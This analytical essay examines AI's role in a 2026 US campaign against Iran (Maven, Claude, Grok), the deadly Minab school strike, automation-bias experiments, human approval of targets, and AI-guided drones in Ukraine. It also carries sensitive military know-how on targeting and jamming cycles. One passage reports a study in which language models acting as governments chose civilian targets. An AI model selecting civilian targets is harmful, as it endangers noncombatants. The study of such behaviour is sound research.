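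The type of bomb changed much more than the number of flights did. According to StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2003), guided bombs made up about 7 percent of those dropped in 1991 and two-thirds of those dropped in 2003. An aircraft with unguided bombs may need several flights to destroy one bridge, while one with guided bombs can attack several targets in a single flight. The number of targets hit per day would therefore have risen after 1991 even without Maven.

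Over a whole campaign, the contrast with 2003 disappears or even reverses. In roughly a month of that war, coalition aircraft struck about 19,900 aimpoints (the exact spots where crews want their weapons to land), or about 660 per day. This is nearly twice the average number of targets the United States struck per day in Iran. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a target can contain several aimpoints and many of the 2003 attacks supported troops on the ground. Still, they are no evidence that the United States sustained a faster pace of bombing in Iran than it had without AI. Combat flights also seem to have achieved about as much in both wars, with each hitting around one aimpoint in 2003 and around one target in 2026.

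Preparation also explains much of the first day. According to the defence news site Army Recognition, the opening strikes drew on lists that Central Command had prepared in advance. According to a second Hvylya report, its intelligence staff keep a database of thousands of potential targets, and its daily orders typically look two days ahead. The United States and Israel had also bombed Iran in June 2025. A target chosen and checked in January can be struck on 28 February whether the analysis took an hour or a month. Israel's 2024 offensive in Lebanon followed the same pattern. Israel claimed to have struck 1,600 targets in the first 24 hours, more than the Americans struck on their first day in Iran, and its daily rate then dropped.

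Preparation also distorts the 2003 baseline. Chapman, writing in the US Air Force Association's magazine, describes a months-long, undeclared bombing operation that wore down Iraq's forces before the official start of the war. Newman, in *The Iraqi File*, quotes the general in charge of the air war as saying that his side had more preparation "than perhaps some people realize". The official first day of 2003 therefore looks smaller than it was, because some of the work of a first day had already been done.

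AI may well have helped to write the target lists. Rudaw reported that Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in March that preparing 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion took 50 to 100 analysts six months, and that one person did the equivalent for Iran in two weeks. His company sells the software, so his figures deserve some suspicion. If they are right, the calendar time fell 13-fold and the labour fell at least 650-fold. They also imply that preparing the first day's 1,000 targets took more than a day.

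After the first day, the supply of targets from software probably didn't limit the pace of strikes, since Maven's claimed capacity was at least ten times the number of targets that US forces struck. Army Recognition gives other reasons: aircraft needed maintenance, crews had to rest, and staff had to identify and verify new targets and fit them into the plan. The last is the kind of human limit that the CSET study predicted.

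The strongest argument that AI increased the number of strikes rests on targets that nobody could have listed beforehand. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were dynamic ones that emerged in real time, LatestLY reported. That is about 105 per day and close to a third of the total, whereas planners normally hold back only a few aircraft for such targets. Fast software would help most with these targets, but control of the air would also help, because aircraft no longer threatened by missiles can wait overhead for targets to appear. Caine credited rapid command-and-control systems but did not estimate how many of these targets US forces would have missed without AI.

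*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, says that AI "seemingly enabled" the rate of strikes. Even that cautious wording may overstate AI's role on the first day. It is more plausible that AI enabled the rate of strikes in later weeks and affected how many staff were needed to keep the campaign going.

### Who gets the credit

Officials and journalists have also disagreed about which AI was involved. Most accounts name Claude, the model behind Maven's language functions. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, adds Lattice, the defence company Anduril's system for combining sensor data. In remarks carried by Jewish World Review, Captain Timothy Hawkins, a Central Command spokesman, named no model and described a more modest role, in which AI screened incoming data so that analysts could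 concentrate on verifying it.

In June 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, gave a sworn statement in a lawsuit alleging that data centres run by Elon Musk's company xAI were illegally polluting Black communities. *Pentagon officials say Grok was used to fire 2,000 missiles at Iran* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Stanley called keeping xAI's model Grok running a matter of "paramount national security". He linked Grok to an operation that sent 2,000 munitions at 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours. The administration was supporting xAI in the case, as *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) also notes.

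The figure of 2,000 in 96 hours is close to Central Command's count of all the targets US forces struck in the first four days, so it can't be a separate total for Grok unless the other models contributed nothing. The accounts don't have to conflict, because staff may have used Claude, Grok and Lattice for different parts of the same work. But even a sworn statement is poor evidence of how much a product did if it was written to persuade a judge that the product is indispensable. No chatbot fired any missiles, contrary to what the headline suggests. Defense One (2026) notes that Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target.

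### Time per target

Less is known about how long each target took. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, divides a day by about 500 targets and concludes that each got just under three minutes of thought. He calls this a terrible rush for the person giving final approval.

The arithmetic is right, but it measures throughput, which equals the time available per target only if one person reviewed every target in sequence, around the clock. If ten teams worked in parallel, each would have nearly half an hour per target. A target that Central Command had listed in advance might have had weeks of attention before anyone approved the strike. Review time could still have been very short for some targets, especially dynamic ones. The first day's strikes apparently included one on a girls' school in Minab, which suggests that some targets received too little checking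 at any stage.

Brennan cites one specific measurement of time saved. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, said AI cut the time for getting intelligence to the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, which is at least 400 times faster. The intelligence warned aircrews of threats, and a half-hour delay could make a warning useless. This is the clearest sign in either war that AI made something faster in a way that mattered immediately, but we can learn little from it about how long people took to choose and approve targets.

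### After the ceasefire

Cooper declared that the United States had achieved its military objectives in under 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to project power beyond its borders. The opening strikes had killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many senior commanders. If the war had ended within those 40 days, it would have been slightly shorter than the 43-day Gulf War of 1991.

In June the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding meant to end the war. That month Turse (2026) argued in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives* that President Trump had achieved none of his stated goals. By July US forces were bombing Iran's southern coast and the area around the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage through which tankers leave the Persian Gulf, and Iran was striking back at targets as far away as Jordan.

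After two weeks of this, Cooper recommended stopping. O'Connor writes that the list of designated targets in Iran was mostly exhausted by then, and presents this as a sign of diminishing returns. Ynet's *CENTCOM chief urged halt to Hormuz strikes as targets ran out* (2026), relaying the same Axios report, states more precisely that Cooper said US forces had struck most of the targets chosen for the Hormuz campaign. About 20 percent of the targets identified for Operation Epic Fury remained. Cooper described attacking them as a possible next step if Trump decided to resume major combat, but otherwise saw no purpose in continuing. Trump paused the strikes on 24 July.

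So the United States still had things to bomb in Iran, but none left whose destruction Cooper thought would serve the limited campaign. Faster software can add useful targets to a list only if more of them exist and someone can find them. O'Connor compares Cooper's problem with remarks by General Curtis LeMay during the Korean War and by Donald Rumsfeld during the war in Afghanistan, which suggests that long before they had AI, air forces could strike targets faster than they could list new ones.

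Weapons were another limit. The shortage was worst in interceptors, the missiles that shoot down incoming missiles. *IISS Says Iran War Depleted US Missile Stocks, Straining Pacific Commitments* (2026), a summary of work by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, cites these CSIS estimates for the fighting up to April:

| Weapon | Used | Share of pre-war stock |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot interceptors | 1,060 to 1,430 | 45 to 61 percent |
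| THAAD interceptors | 190 to 290 | 53 to 81 percent |
| Tomahawk cruise missiles | at least 1,000 | about a third |

By November, CSIS estimated that the military had used about two-thirds of its Patriot interceptors, according to *America's missile stockpiles will take years to rebuild after Iran* (John, 2026). Lockheed Martin makes about 600 of the newest type a year. The military had been buying an average of 86 Tomahawks a year and fired nearly 12 years' worth. CSIS doesn't expect it to finish replacing them until late 2030.

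Park (2026), in *Munition Inventories*, finds that some stocks are in good shape and only a few are critically short. Within three weeks of the war's start, US forces had switched mainly to cheaper short-range bombs, which let them keep attacking. Interceptors had no such easy substitute, and attacking Iran without them meant leaving bases and allies exposed to retaliation. Caine privately warned Trump about this in July, according to Ynet. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026) adds that the shortage reportedly persuaded Trump to call off a major attack that month. Omani diplomats were also negotiating with Tehran at the time, so the shortage was one reason among several.

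ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported on 7 December that talks had stalled and that the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though far less intensely than in March. The US Navy was blockading Iran's ports, and Iran claimed control of the strait. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported that a senior Iranian official called his country's seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable. US forces had destroyed two mine-laying sea drones within a week, and tankers were still coming under attack. Iran's control of the strait was incomplete, however, as Central Command said it had guided more than 4,000 commercial vessels out of the Gulf in recent months. The war in Iran provides no more evidence than the war in Gaza that AI makes war "faster" in the third sense, by ending it sooner.

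### Wasted speed or irrelevant speed

One reading of this outcome is that AI made operations faster, but US strategy failed to make use of the speed. Brennan argues that the war showed the benefits of decades of investment in shortening the kill chain. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely performed as programmed. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and were surprised when the war turned out otherwise. On this view, the United States had a real advantage that a government with clearer aims might have used to reach a settlement.

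Some evidence suggests that the early pace mattered. According to CSIS, Iran's missile and drone launches fell sharply after the first four days. Each launcher that US and Israeli aircraft destroyed in that time left fewer missiles to intercept later, and interceptors turned out to be scarce. A slower opening might have used up the stock sooner. The comparison with earlier wars suggests that prepared target lists and guided bombs would have given the attackers much of that pace even without AI.

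The other reading is that tempo never limited success. Arquilla calls the war another failure of strategic air power, this time using AI, and blames the Air Force's obsession with tempo for its mistakes. Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran* judges the bombing tactically impressive, though the strait stayed closed and Iran retaliated across the region. O'Connor points out that the United States also had overwhelming firepower in Korea, Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, without decisive results. Iran could make shipowners afraid of the strait without matching the Americans' pace. It only had to keep enough drones, mines and missiles, which a force can hide along a coast and replace slowly.

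On both readings, the targeting was fast and the result poor. They differ over whether a better strategy could have used the speed. The evidence from the opening days doesn't settle this, because nobody knows what would have been lost by attacking more slowly. By July the evidence favours the second reading. Cooper had the software, the aircraft and a list of further targets, and he advised Trump to stop because more strikes of the same kind would achieve nothing.

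## What happens to checking and judgement when decisions come faster

Admiral Cooper had two weeks of strikes to look back on before he recommended stopping. People who approve individual targets have far less time. At the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, a staff of 20 would have 72 seconds per decision, or 36 if an analyst and a lawyer both had to look at every case.

More strikes also mean more mistakes, unless the error rate falls. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that one strike in 100 hits something it shouldn't. A force that strikes 30 targets a day would make about two mistakes a week, and at 300 a day it would make 21. To get back to about two a week while still striking 300 targets a day, it would have to cut its error rate to one in 1,000.

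The error rate could also rise, because hurried people check less well. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 50 of them are wrong. A careful reviewer who catches 90 percent of the wrong ones lets five through, while a hurried one who catches half lets 25 through. But a force that works through a fixed list faster, and checks it equally well, makes the same number of mistakes sooner. Speed adds mistakes if it lengthens the list, weakens the checks, or lets the force repeat a mistake before anyone notices it.

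### Trusting the machine too much, or too little

A reviewer's trust in the software affects how many mistakes he or she catches. Too much trust, known as automation bias, can lead an officer to approve a wrong target because the software proposed it (an error of commission) or miss a threat because no alarm sounded (an error of omission). The opposite failing, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as an airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

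Better software does not necessarily make the reviewer's job easier. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors when software was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Presumably they stop looking for mistakes they rarely find.

Horowitz and Kahn tested for both failings in an earlier study, published in 2024, of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by three features of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to classify each of ten aircraft, with some features partly or fully hidden. They then usually received a recommendation, which they believed came from either a human analyst or an AI, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right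 and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew more.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The results below come from the easier rounds, in which respondents could see enough to check the AI's answer.

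| Response to AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed the advice when it was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct advice, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

When the AI was wrong, the public followed it nearly one time in five and the cadets about one time in twelve, according to the adjusted estimates. These are more informative than the figures Kahn and colleagues emphasise, 3.9 and 9.0 percent, which make automation bias look rarer than it was. The number of rounds suggests that the lower figures include rounds in which the AI was right, when nobody could make this mistake.

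The figures for distrust are harder to interpret because they count everyone who did not switch after correct advice, apparently including people who had the right answer from the start. They therefore don't show that people reject good advice from a machine nearly half the time. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate distrust of the machine from people's confidence in their first answer.

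The cadets also responded sensibly to what they knew about the adviser. They switched answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when told it was well tested and 4.6 percent when told it was not, and they treated human and machine advisers almost alike. Training may explain this, but the cadets and the public differed in other ways. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent, barely better than guessing. The difference in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for these scores. The public had also taken the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

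The experiment does not show how automation bias changes when people have less time for each decision, or what happens to an officer reviewing the 300th target of a shift. Kahn and colleagues point out that an organisation can cause the same errors by ordering staff to trust software more than they should. They doubt the reports that officers had only seconds to review Lavender's suggestions, and attribute the results to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted.

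### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to one Iranian report cited by Airwars, the first missile came at 11:20 and a second shortly afterwards. Parents were hurrying to the school to take their children home, according to a Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Air Force Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12. Other counts range from just over 150 to 182. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) gives the highest count, citing Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 adults. Air Force Times uses 168 for all the dead and CNN uses it for children alone, so one of them has probably mislabelled the figure.

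The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images. By 2026 the school had its own website.

The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps the US military develop targets, still had the building labelled as a military target when it passed the information to Central Command. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026) cites people briefed on an inquiry's preliminary findings for this. The Post's sources were less certain. One said the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. Another mentioned an arms depot in the same area and didn't know whether US forces had hit the school by mistake.

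At least one analyst had noticed the problem. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) dates the analyst's concerns to as early as 2019. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, investigators found two central failures: the military had missed the analyst's note, and its systems did not share information.

Commanders also had more recent warnings. CNN reported in July that senior officers had bypassed notices in critical databases warning that the intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. In the version of the story on KEYT, two sources said the officers did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had already argued in March that the use of old intelligence showed a failure to take all the feasible precautions required by the law of war.

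There is much less evidence about AI's role in the strike. Defense One argued that the strike showed Maven had made targeting too fast for people to validate each step. Just Security reported that investigators were considering whether an AI-assisted mapping system had contributed, though officials called this unlikely. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans. More than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth what part AI had played in selecting targets (Common Dreams, *Question for Hegseth*, 2026). The military has published nothing that shows whether its AI tools proposed or ranked the school, or failed to flag it.

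The evidence so far points to an outdated label and to commanders who went ahead despite warnings. The label had probably been wrong for about ten years, so fast software didn't create the error, but haste may have kept people from catching it. If rechecking each target took half an hour, 20 analysts could have rechecked 1,000 targets in just over three working days. Commanders may have had reasons not to wait, such as the need for surprise, but no published account explains why the rechecking could not have started earlier.

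Investigators delivered their findings to Central Command in April, and in July CNN's sources said that only a handful of officers could read them. A US official said the delay was because the failures went back years and needed further examination. The Associated Press (2026) reported that after more than 120 days the Trump administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released the findings, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been hit. According to Amnesty International USA, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would limit Hegseth's travel funds until he releases the investigation. In September the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV published *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike on Minab* (2026), and attributed its account to officials involved in the inquiry.

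The most important facts here are still not public: how long anyone looked at this target, what software showed them, and who decided to go ahead.

### Whether approval amounts to control

If the Post's source is right that the building was an approved target, human approval did not protect the school. On 16 September 2026 witnesses told Congress that such approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The hearing appears to be *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House of Representatives forum that cannot write laws. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a governance institute and a university ethics centre. None represented the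 Pentagon or a company that makes the software, so the hearing tells us more about the critics' case than about how officers actually review targets.

Critics worry that people keep the right to refuse a proposal but lose the means to use it. Marijan writes in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that as targeting speeds up, judgement risks becoming procedural instead of reflective. An officer with 36 seconds can confirm that a form is complete, but can hardly look for a wall that appeared ten years ago. For approval to count as control, the officer would need time, evidence from a different source than the proposal, and a real chance of being heard when saying no.

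Several proposals in Congress would make human approval a legal requirement. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a bill that would require human oversight of any intentionally lethal use of AI-enabled weapons. For the first five years, commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets with a source that doesn't use AI. Missile defences would be exempt. The House Armed Services Committee wants to extend the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. An expert interviewed by Oyer and O'Shaughnessy (2026) called the House's measure a step forward, but warned that without accountability it might preserve only the appearance of human control.

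The five-year rule might not have saved the school. Current evidence suggests the faulty information came from Defense Intelligence Agency files, the kind of source commanders would consult to check an AI's suggestion. Commanders who checked those files would have found the school listed as a military target. A rule limiting the age of evidence, such as requiring a recent image of every building, would have addressed the problem more directly.

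### Using the saved time to check

Faster analysis could also improve checking. Suppose a target takes 30 minutes of staff time, 25 to gather data and five to judge it, and software cuts the gathering to five. The same staff could then spend 25 minutes judging each target, or keep spending five and handle three times as many targets. The quality of the checking therefore depends on how commanders use the time saved.

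Machines can also scan the many images that analysts never reach. Software that compared new satellite images with old labels could have detected the wall at Minab, and a simple web search might have found the school's website. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* states that AI targeting platforms can already flag old data and prompt further verification, if planners configure them that way. On this view, if an AI system did receive outdated data at Minab, the fault lay in how people had set it up.

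This is a good argument for building such tools, but at Minab a warning existed and commanders bypassed it. Another warning would have helped only if they could not easily ignore it, for example if the software withheld the target until someone had examined a recent image. Commanders would have to accept the delays, including some for valid targets.

There is also reason to doubt that the Pentagon would use the saved time to protect civilians. Amnesty International USA, commenting on an inspector general's report, says the Pentagon has been shrinking and defunding the offices responsible for reducing civilian harm. Amnesty campaigns on this issue, but others can verify its claims about staff and budgets.

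Systematic assessment after strikes would show which effect is larger. The military normally assesses a noteworthy strike in three stages. The first two establish what was hit and how badly, and in the third, analysts review all the relevant intelligence. At Minab, the military completed the first two stages within a week. By then, US forces had probably struck more than 3,000 targets, going by Central Command's totals. CNN's sources said the third stage had not begun by early July, while a US official said the independent investigation was meant to replace it.

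Investigating one mistake can explain it but can't give an error rate. Suppose that hurried approval raises the share of wrongful strikes from 1 to 2 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, assessors would need to examine about 2,300 hurried strikes and 2,300 slower ones. The campaign in Iran had enough targets for this. Assessors would have to choose the strikes at random, because those that reach the news are unrepresentative. They would also have to compare similar targets, because a moving launcher needs faster approval and is also easier to get wrong. Finally, they would need records of how long each review took, how old the intelligence was and whether software had proposed the target.

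Armed forces could use training exercises to test whether people catch fewer errors when decisions come faster. Airport security services insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. Armed forces could insert false targets into exercises in the same way, and measure how many get past the people checking them as the pace increases.

### Cheap prediction and the value of judgement

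Approving a target involves judgement as well as checking. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued that AI makes people more important in war. They treat AI as a way to make prediction easier, where prediction means using available information to fill in what is missing, such as whether an object in an image is a launcher. A decision also needs data, action and judgement, by which they mean deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. When something becomes easier to get, whatever people use with it becomes more valuable, so easier prediction should raise the value of good data and good judgement.

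Suppose that a model gives a building a 90 percent chance of being a launcher site and a 10 percent chance of being a school. Let L be the value of destroying the launcher and S the harm of hitting the school. Weighing these alone, a commander should strike only if

0.9 × L > 0.1 × S

that is, if hitting the school would be less than nine times as bad as destroying the launcher would be good. If the model becomes 99 percent sure, the nine becomes 99. Better prediction changes the odds, but someone still has to decide how much S and L are worth, and the law forbids some strikes whatever the answer.

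Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that automation works best where the data are good and the aims are clear, as in much of logistics. It is premature when the aims are clear but the data are poor. People and machines should work together when the aims are difficult but the data are good, and the decision should stay with people if the data are also poor.

The recent wars mostly support the argument. At Minab the data were bad, and commanders judged that striking quickly was worth the risk of using them. In Gaza, according to Abraham's sources, people loosened the limits on civilian harm, a decision that no targeting software could have made for them. In July, Cooper had a list of further targets and judged that hitting them would achieve nothing. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) describes how, under British doctrine, a legal adviser assesses whether a strike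 would be lawful and a policy adviser assesses whether it would be wise. A lawful strike can still split a coalition or turn a local population against the force.

Although judgement has become more valuable, armed forces may not supply more of it, because they may see the savings in staff at once and the harm from poor judgement only much later. The argument also gives only limited support to human approval in general. The West Point experiment tested whether people could correct a machine's prediction. As machines improve, people may have less to add to the predictions, but they would still have to decide how much harm to accept.

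Even that part may not stay entirely with people. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had three language models act as national governments in 90 simulated crises. All three chose some civilian targets. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. These models are now old, and nobody had adapted them for military use, so the results can't be used to estimate Maven's error rate. But the difference between the models suggests that a headquarters could switch models and get draft plans that would cause more civilian harm, without any commander having decided to accept it.

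## The race between new weapons and countermeasures in Ukraine

Even when an officer approves a target in 36 seconds, the strike can fail if the enemy has learned to stop the weapon since it was designed. In Ukraine, which Russia invaded in February 2022, both armies keep changing their drones for this reason. The most common type is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small, explosive-carrying aircraft that a pilot steers into the target using video from its camera. Drones cause 75 to 85 percent of casualties near the front line, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*.

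### How an advantage decays

Suppose Ukraine introduces an FPV drone whose radio uses a frequency that Russian jammers don't cover.

1. The new drone appears. It hits more often than the old one because its pilots keep their video and control links.
2. The enemy studies it. Russian soldiers collect wrecks, record the signals and take the radio apart.
3. The enemy responds. Russia can retune its jammers, which stops the drone, or build a similar one, which gives its own pilots the same benefit.
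4. The response spreads. The first retuned jammers protect only a few units, so Ukraine's advantage fades gradually along the front.
5. Ukraine changes the drone again.

*Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) divides the development of aerial drones during the war's first four years into eight phases. Jamming spread along with drones, and drones that unwind a fibre-optic cable behind them appeared in 2024. The cable carries the pilot's commands, so there is no radio link to jam. According to StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026), 32 percent of Ukraine's drones and 24 percent of Russia's used such cables by April 2026. Most drones still did not, so jamming remained useful.

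A simple model shows why relative speed matters. Say Ukraine needs four weeks to get around a Russian countermeasure, and Russia needs eight weeks to counter a new Ukrainian drone. Ukraine introduces a drone and stays ahead for eight weeks. Russia's countermeasure then works for four weeks, until the next drone arrives. Ukraine is ahead for eight weeks out of every 12, or two-thirds of the time:

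Share of time ahead = enemy's response time / (own response time + enemy's response time)

If both sides need four weeks to counter each other's new weapons, each is ahead half the time. The same is true if both need one week or one year. If both double their speed, they go through twice as many drones, and neither gains on the other.

Ukraine could do even better by releasing a new drone every four weeks without waiting for Russia's response. If every new drone required a new countermeasure, each would be replaced before Russia had finished countering it, and Ukraine would always be ahead. But a jammer that covers a wide band of frequencies can stop several versions at once, just as controlling a drone through a fibre-optic cable defeats every kind of jammer.

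The model also leaves out the time needed to equip the army. If Ukraine's factories take six weeks to supply most units with the new drone, those units have only two weeks to use it before the countermeasure arrives. A side that invents more slowly but manufactures faster may get more use out of each design.

### How long each response takes

In an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, the journalist David Axe quotes two specialists who estimated the length of the cycle in summer 2025. Samuel Bendett, of the research organisation CNA, put it at two weeks to three months. The war correspondent David Kirichenko thought a few months was typical but a few weeks was possible, for example when the Russians changed frequencies to avoid jamming. Both estimates are informed impressions, and they cover changes of very different sizes.

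Axe also describes how, in October 2025, the Russians began attacking with vehicles in thick fog because most Ukrainian drones had daylight cameras. In early November, Russian vehicles broke through around the city of Pokrovsk. Ukraine then fitted a large share of its small drones with thermal cameras, which detect heat through fog. Russian gains peaked on 1 and 2 December and had fallen by about 85 percent by the end of the year. The tactic therefore worked for roughly two months. The cameras may not explain the whole decline, since Russia also had 35,000 soldiers killed or wounded in December.

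The best-documented case from 2026 took longer. Ukraine had learned to shoot down Russia's propeller-driven attack drones with cheap interceptor drones, so Russia introduced faster ones with jet engines. The jet-powered drones threatened this cheap layer of defence but didn't beat Ukraine's missiles (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*). The share getting through then roughly halved in about five months, according to Ukrainian military figures in *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026). Ukraine intercepted 50 to 60 percent of the jet-powered drones in summer, 66 percent in October and 77.4 percent in the last full week of November.

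The number of drones getting through fell less than the share, if it fell at all. Russia launched 1,126 jet-powered drones in that November week, and 255 escaped interception. In early summer, when nearly half got through, Russia would have needed to launch only about 510 for the same number to get through. Russia was expanding production while Ukraine improved its defences, so the two changes partly cancelled out.

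Russia has also found ways to counter Ukrainian jamming. Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) reports that Russian guided bombs became much more accurate during 2026, and cites researchers who attribute the improvement to modernised satellite equipment.

Russia expected to need longer to counter the Hornet, an American-made attack drone with a range of 150 kilometres. Russian officials said they first saw it in March 2026. In May, a Russian military blogger thought Russia was unlikely to adapt within six to 12 months, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks Herald the Start* (2026). Russian writers said that jamming didn't work against it and that Russia would need many more radars, more interceptors and a shared picture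 of the battlefield.

The 2026 cases took longer than the 2025 estimates, but this doesn't show that the whole cycle has slowed. Retuning a radio takes less work than building an interceptor that can catch a jet, and soldiers presumably still retune radios as quickly as before. The 2026 cases may have taken longer because the weapons were more complicated. In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, Zagorodnyuk (2026) says that both sides' systems are becoming more sophisticated and often more expensive, and that some changes still take only days. As a former Ukrainian defence minister, he knows the system well, but he also wants the West to copy it.

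### What AI adds

An FPV drone is most likely to lose its radio link just before it hits, when it flies low behind trees or hills and nears the target's jammers. AI terminal guidance steers the drone over this last stretch. With the TFL-1, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, the pilot marks a target on the screen, and the software follows that patch of the image and steers towards it, even if the link fails. The TFL-1 works over the final 400 to 500 metres, according to Velhan in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds.

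The software does a small part of the job, but it is the part that jamming disrupts most. A pilot quoted by Reuters said there was "absolutely no way" he could have hit what looked like a tank 20 kilometres away without the software (The Gaze, *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*).

Published hit rates are rough. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate by Kateryna Bondar of CSIS that drones with AI guidance were three or four times as likely to hit their targets as those without it. A Russian Telegram channel that analyses Ukrainian drones gave the Hornet a success rate above 80 percent, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. If FPV drones with AI guidance also hit 80 percent of the time, those without it would hit 20 to 27 percent of the time, based on Bondar's estimate.

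None of these sources describes a controlled test in which the same pilots attacked similar targets under the same jamming, with and without the software. The software should help a lot where jamming is heavy and little where there is none. Skilled pilots may do better than the software when the link is good. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* cites a Forbes report that human pilots remained superior to AI drones with a claimed hit rate of 80 percent.

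In early 2025, only about 0.5 percent of Ukraine's drones, or roughly 10,000, had this guidance. Bondar estimated that the military wanted it on at least half of the drones it bought that year. If half the drones become three or four times as likely to hit and the rest stay the same, the average drone becomes 2 to 2.5 times as likely to hit, much less than the "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power" that Breaking Defense described.

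Axe wrote in Trench Art that AI guidance reached short-range FPV drones on a large scale from 2025 and longer-range winged drones in 2026. One of several suppliers, NORDA Dynamics, had reportedly delivered over 50,000 guidance modules by March 2026. That is just over 1 percent of the four million drones Ukraine reportedly made in 2025, so the goal of putting AI guidance on half of all drones was probably still some way off.

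AI also helps to find targets and analyse drone recordings. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, software can recognise and track objects, navigate, and extract intelligence from sound and text, but it usually needs human help to find, select and attack a target. Developers can also train new models on old video. Hale's *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* reported in June 2026 that the company Enabled Intelligence would use 500,000 hours of this footage for training.

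Automation also helps interceptors, because a faster target leaves the pilot less time. According to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator*, Ukraine has used an interceptor that automated 95 percent of the process from launch to destroying a Russian attack drone. The interceptor's maker went from prototype to successful combat use in less than a year.

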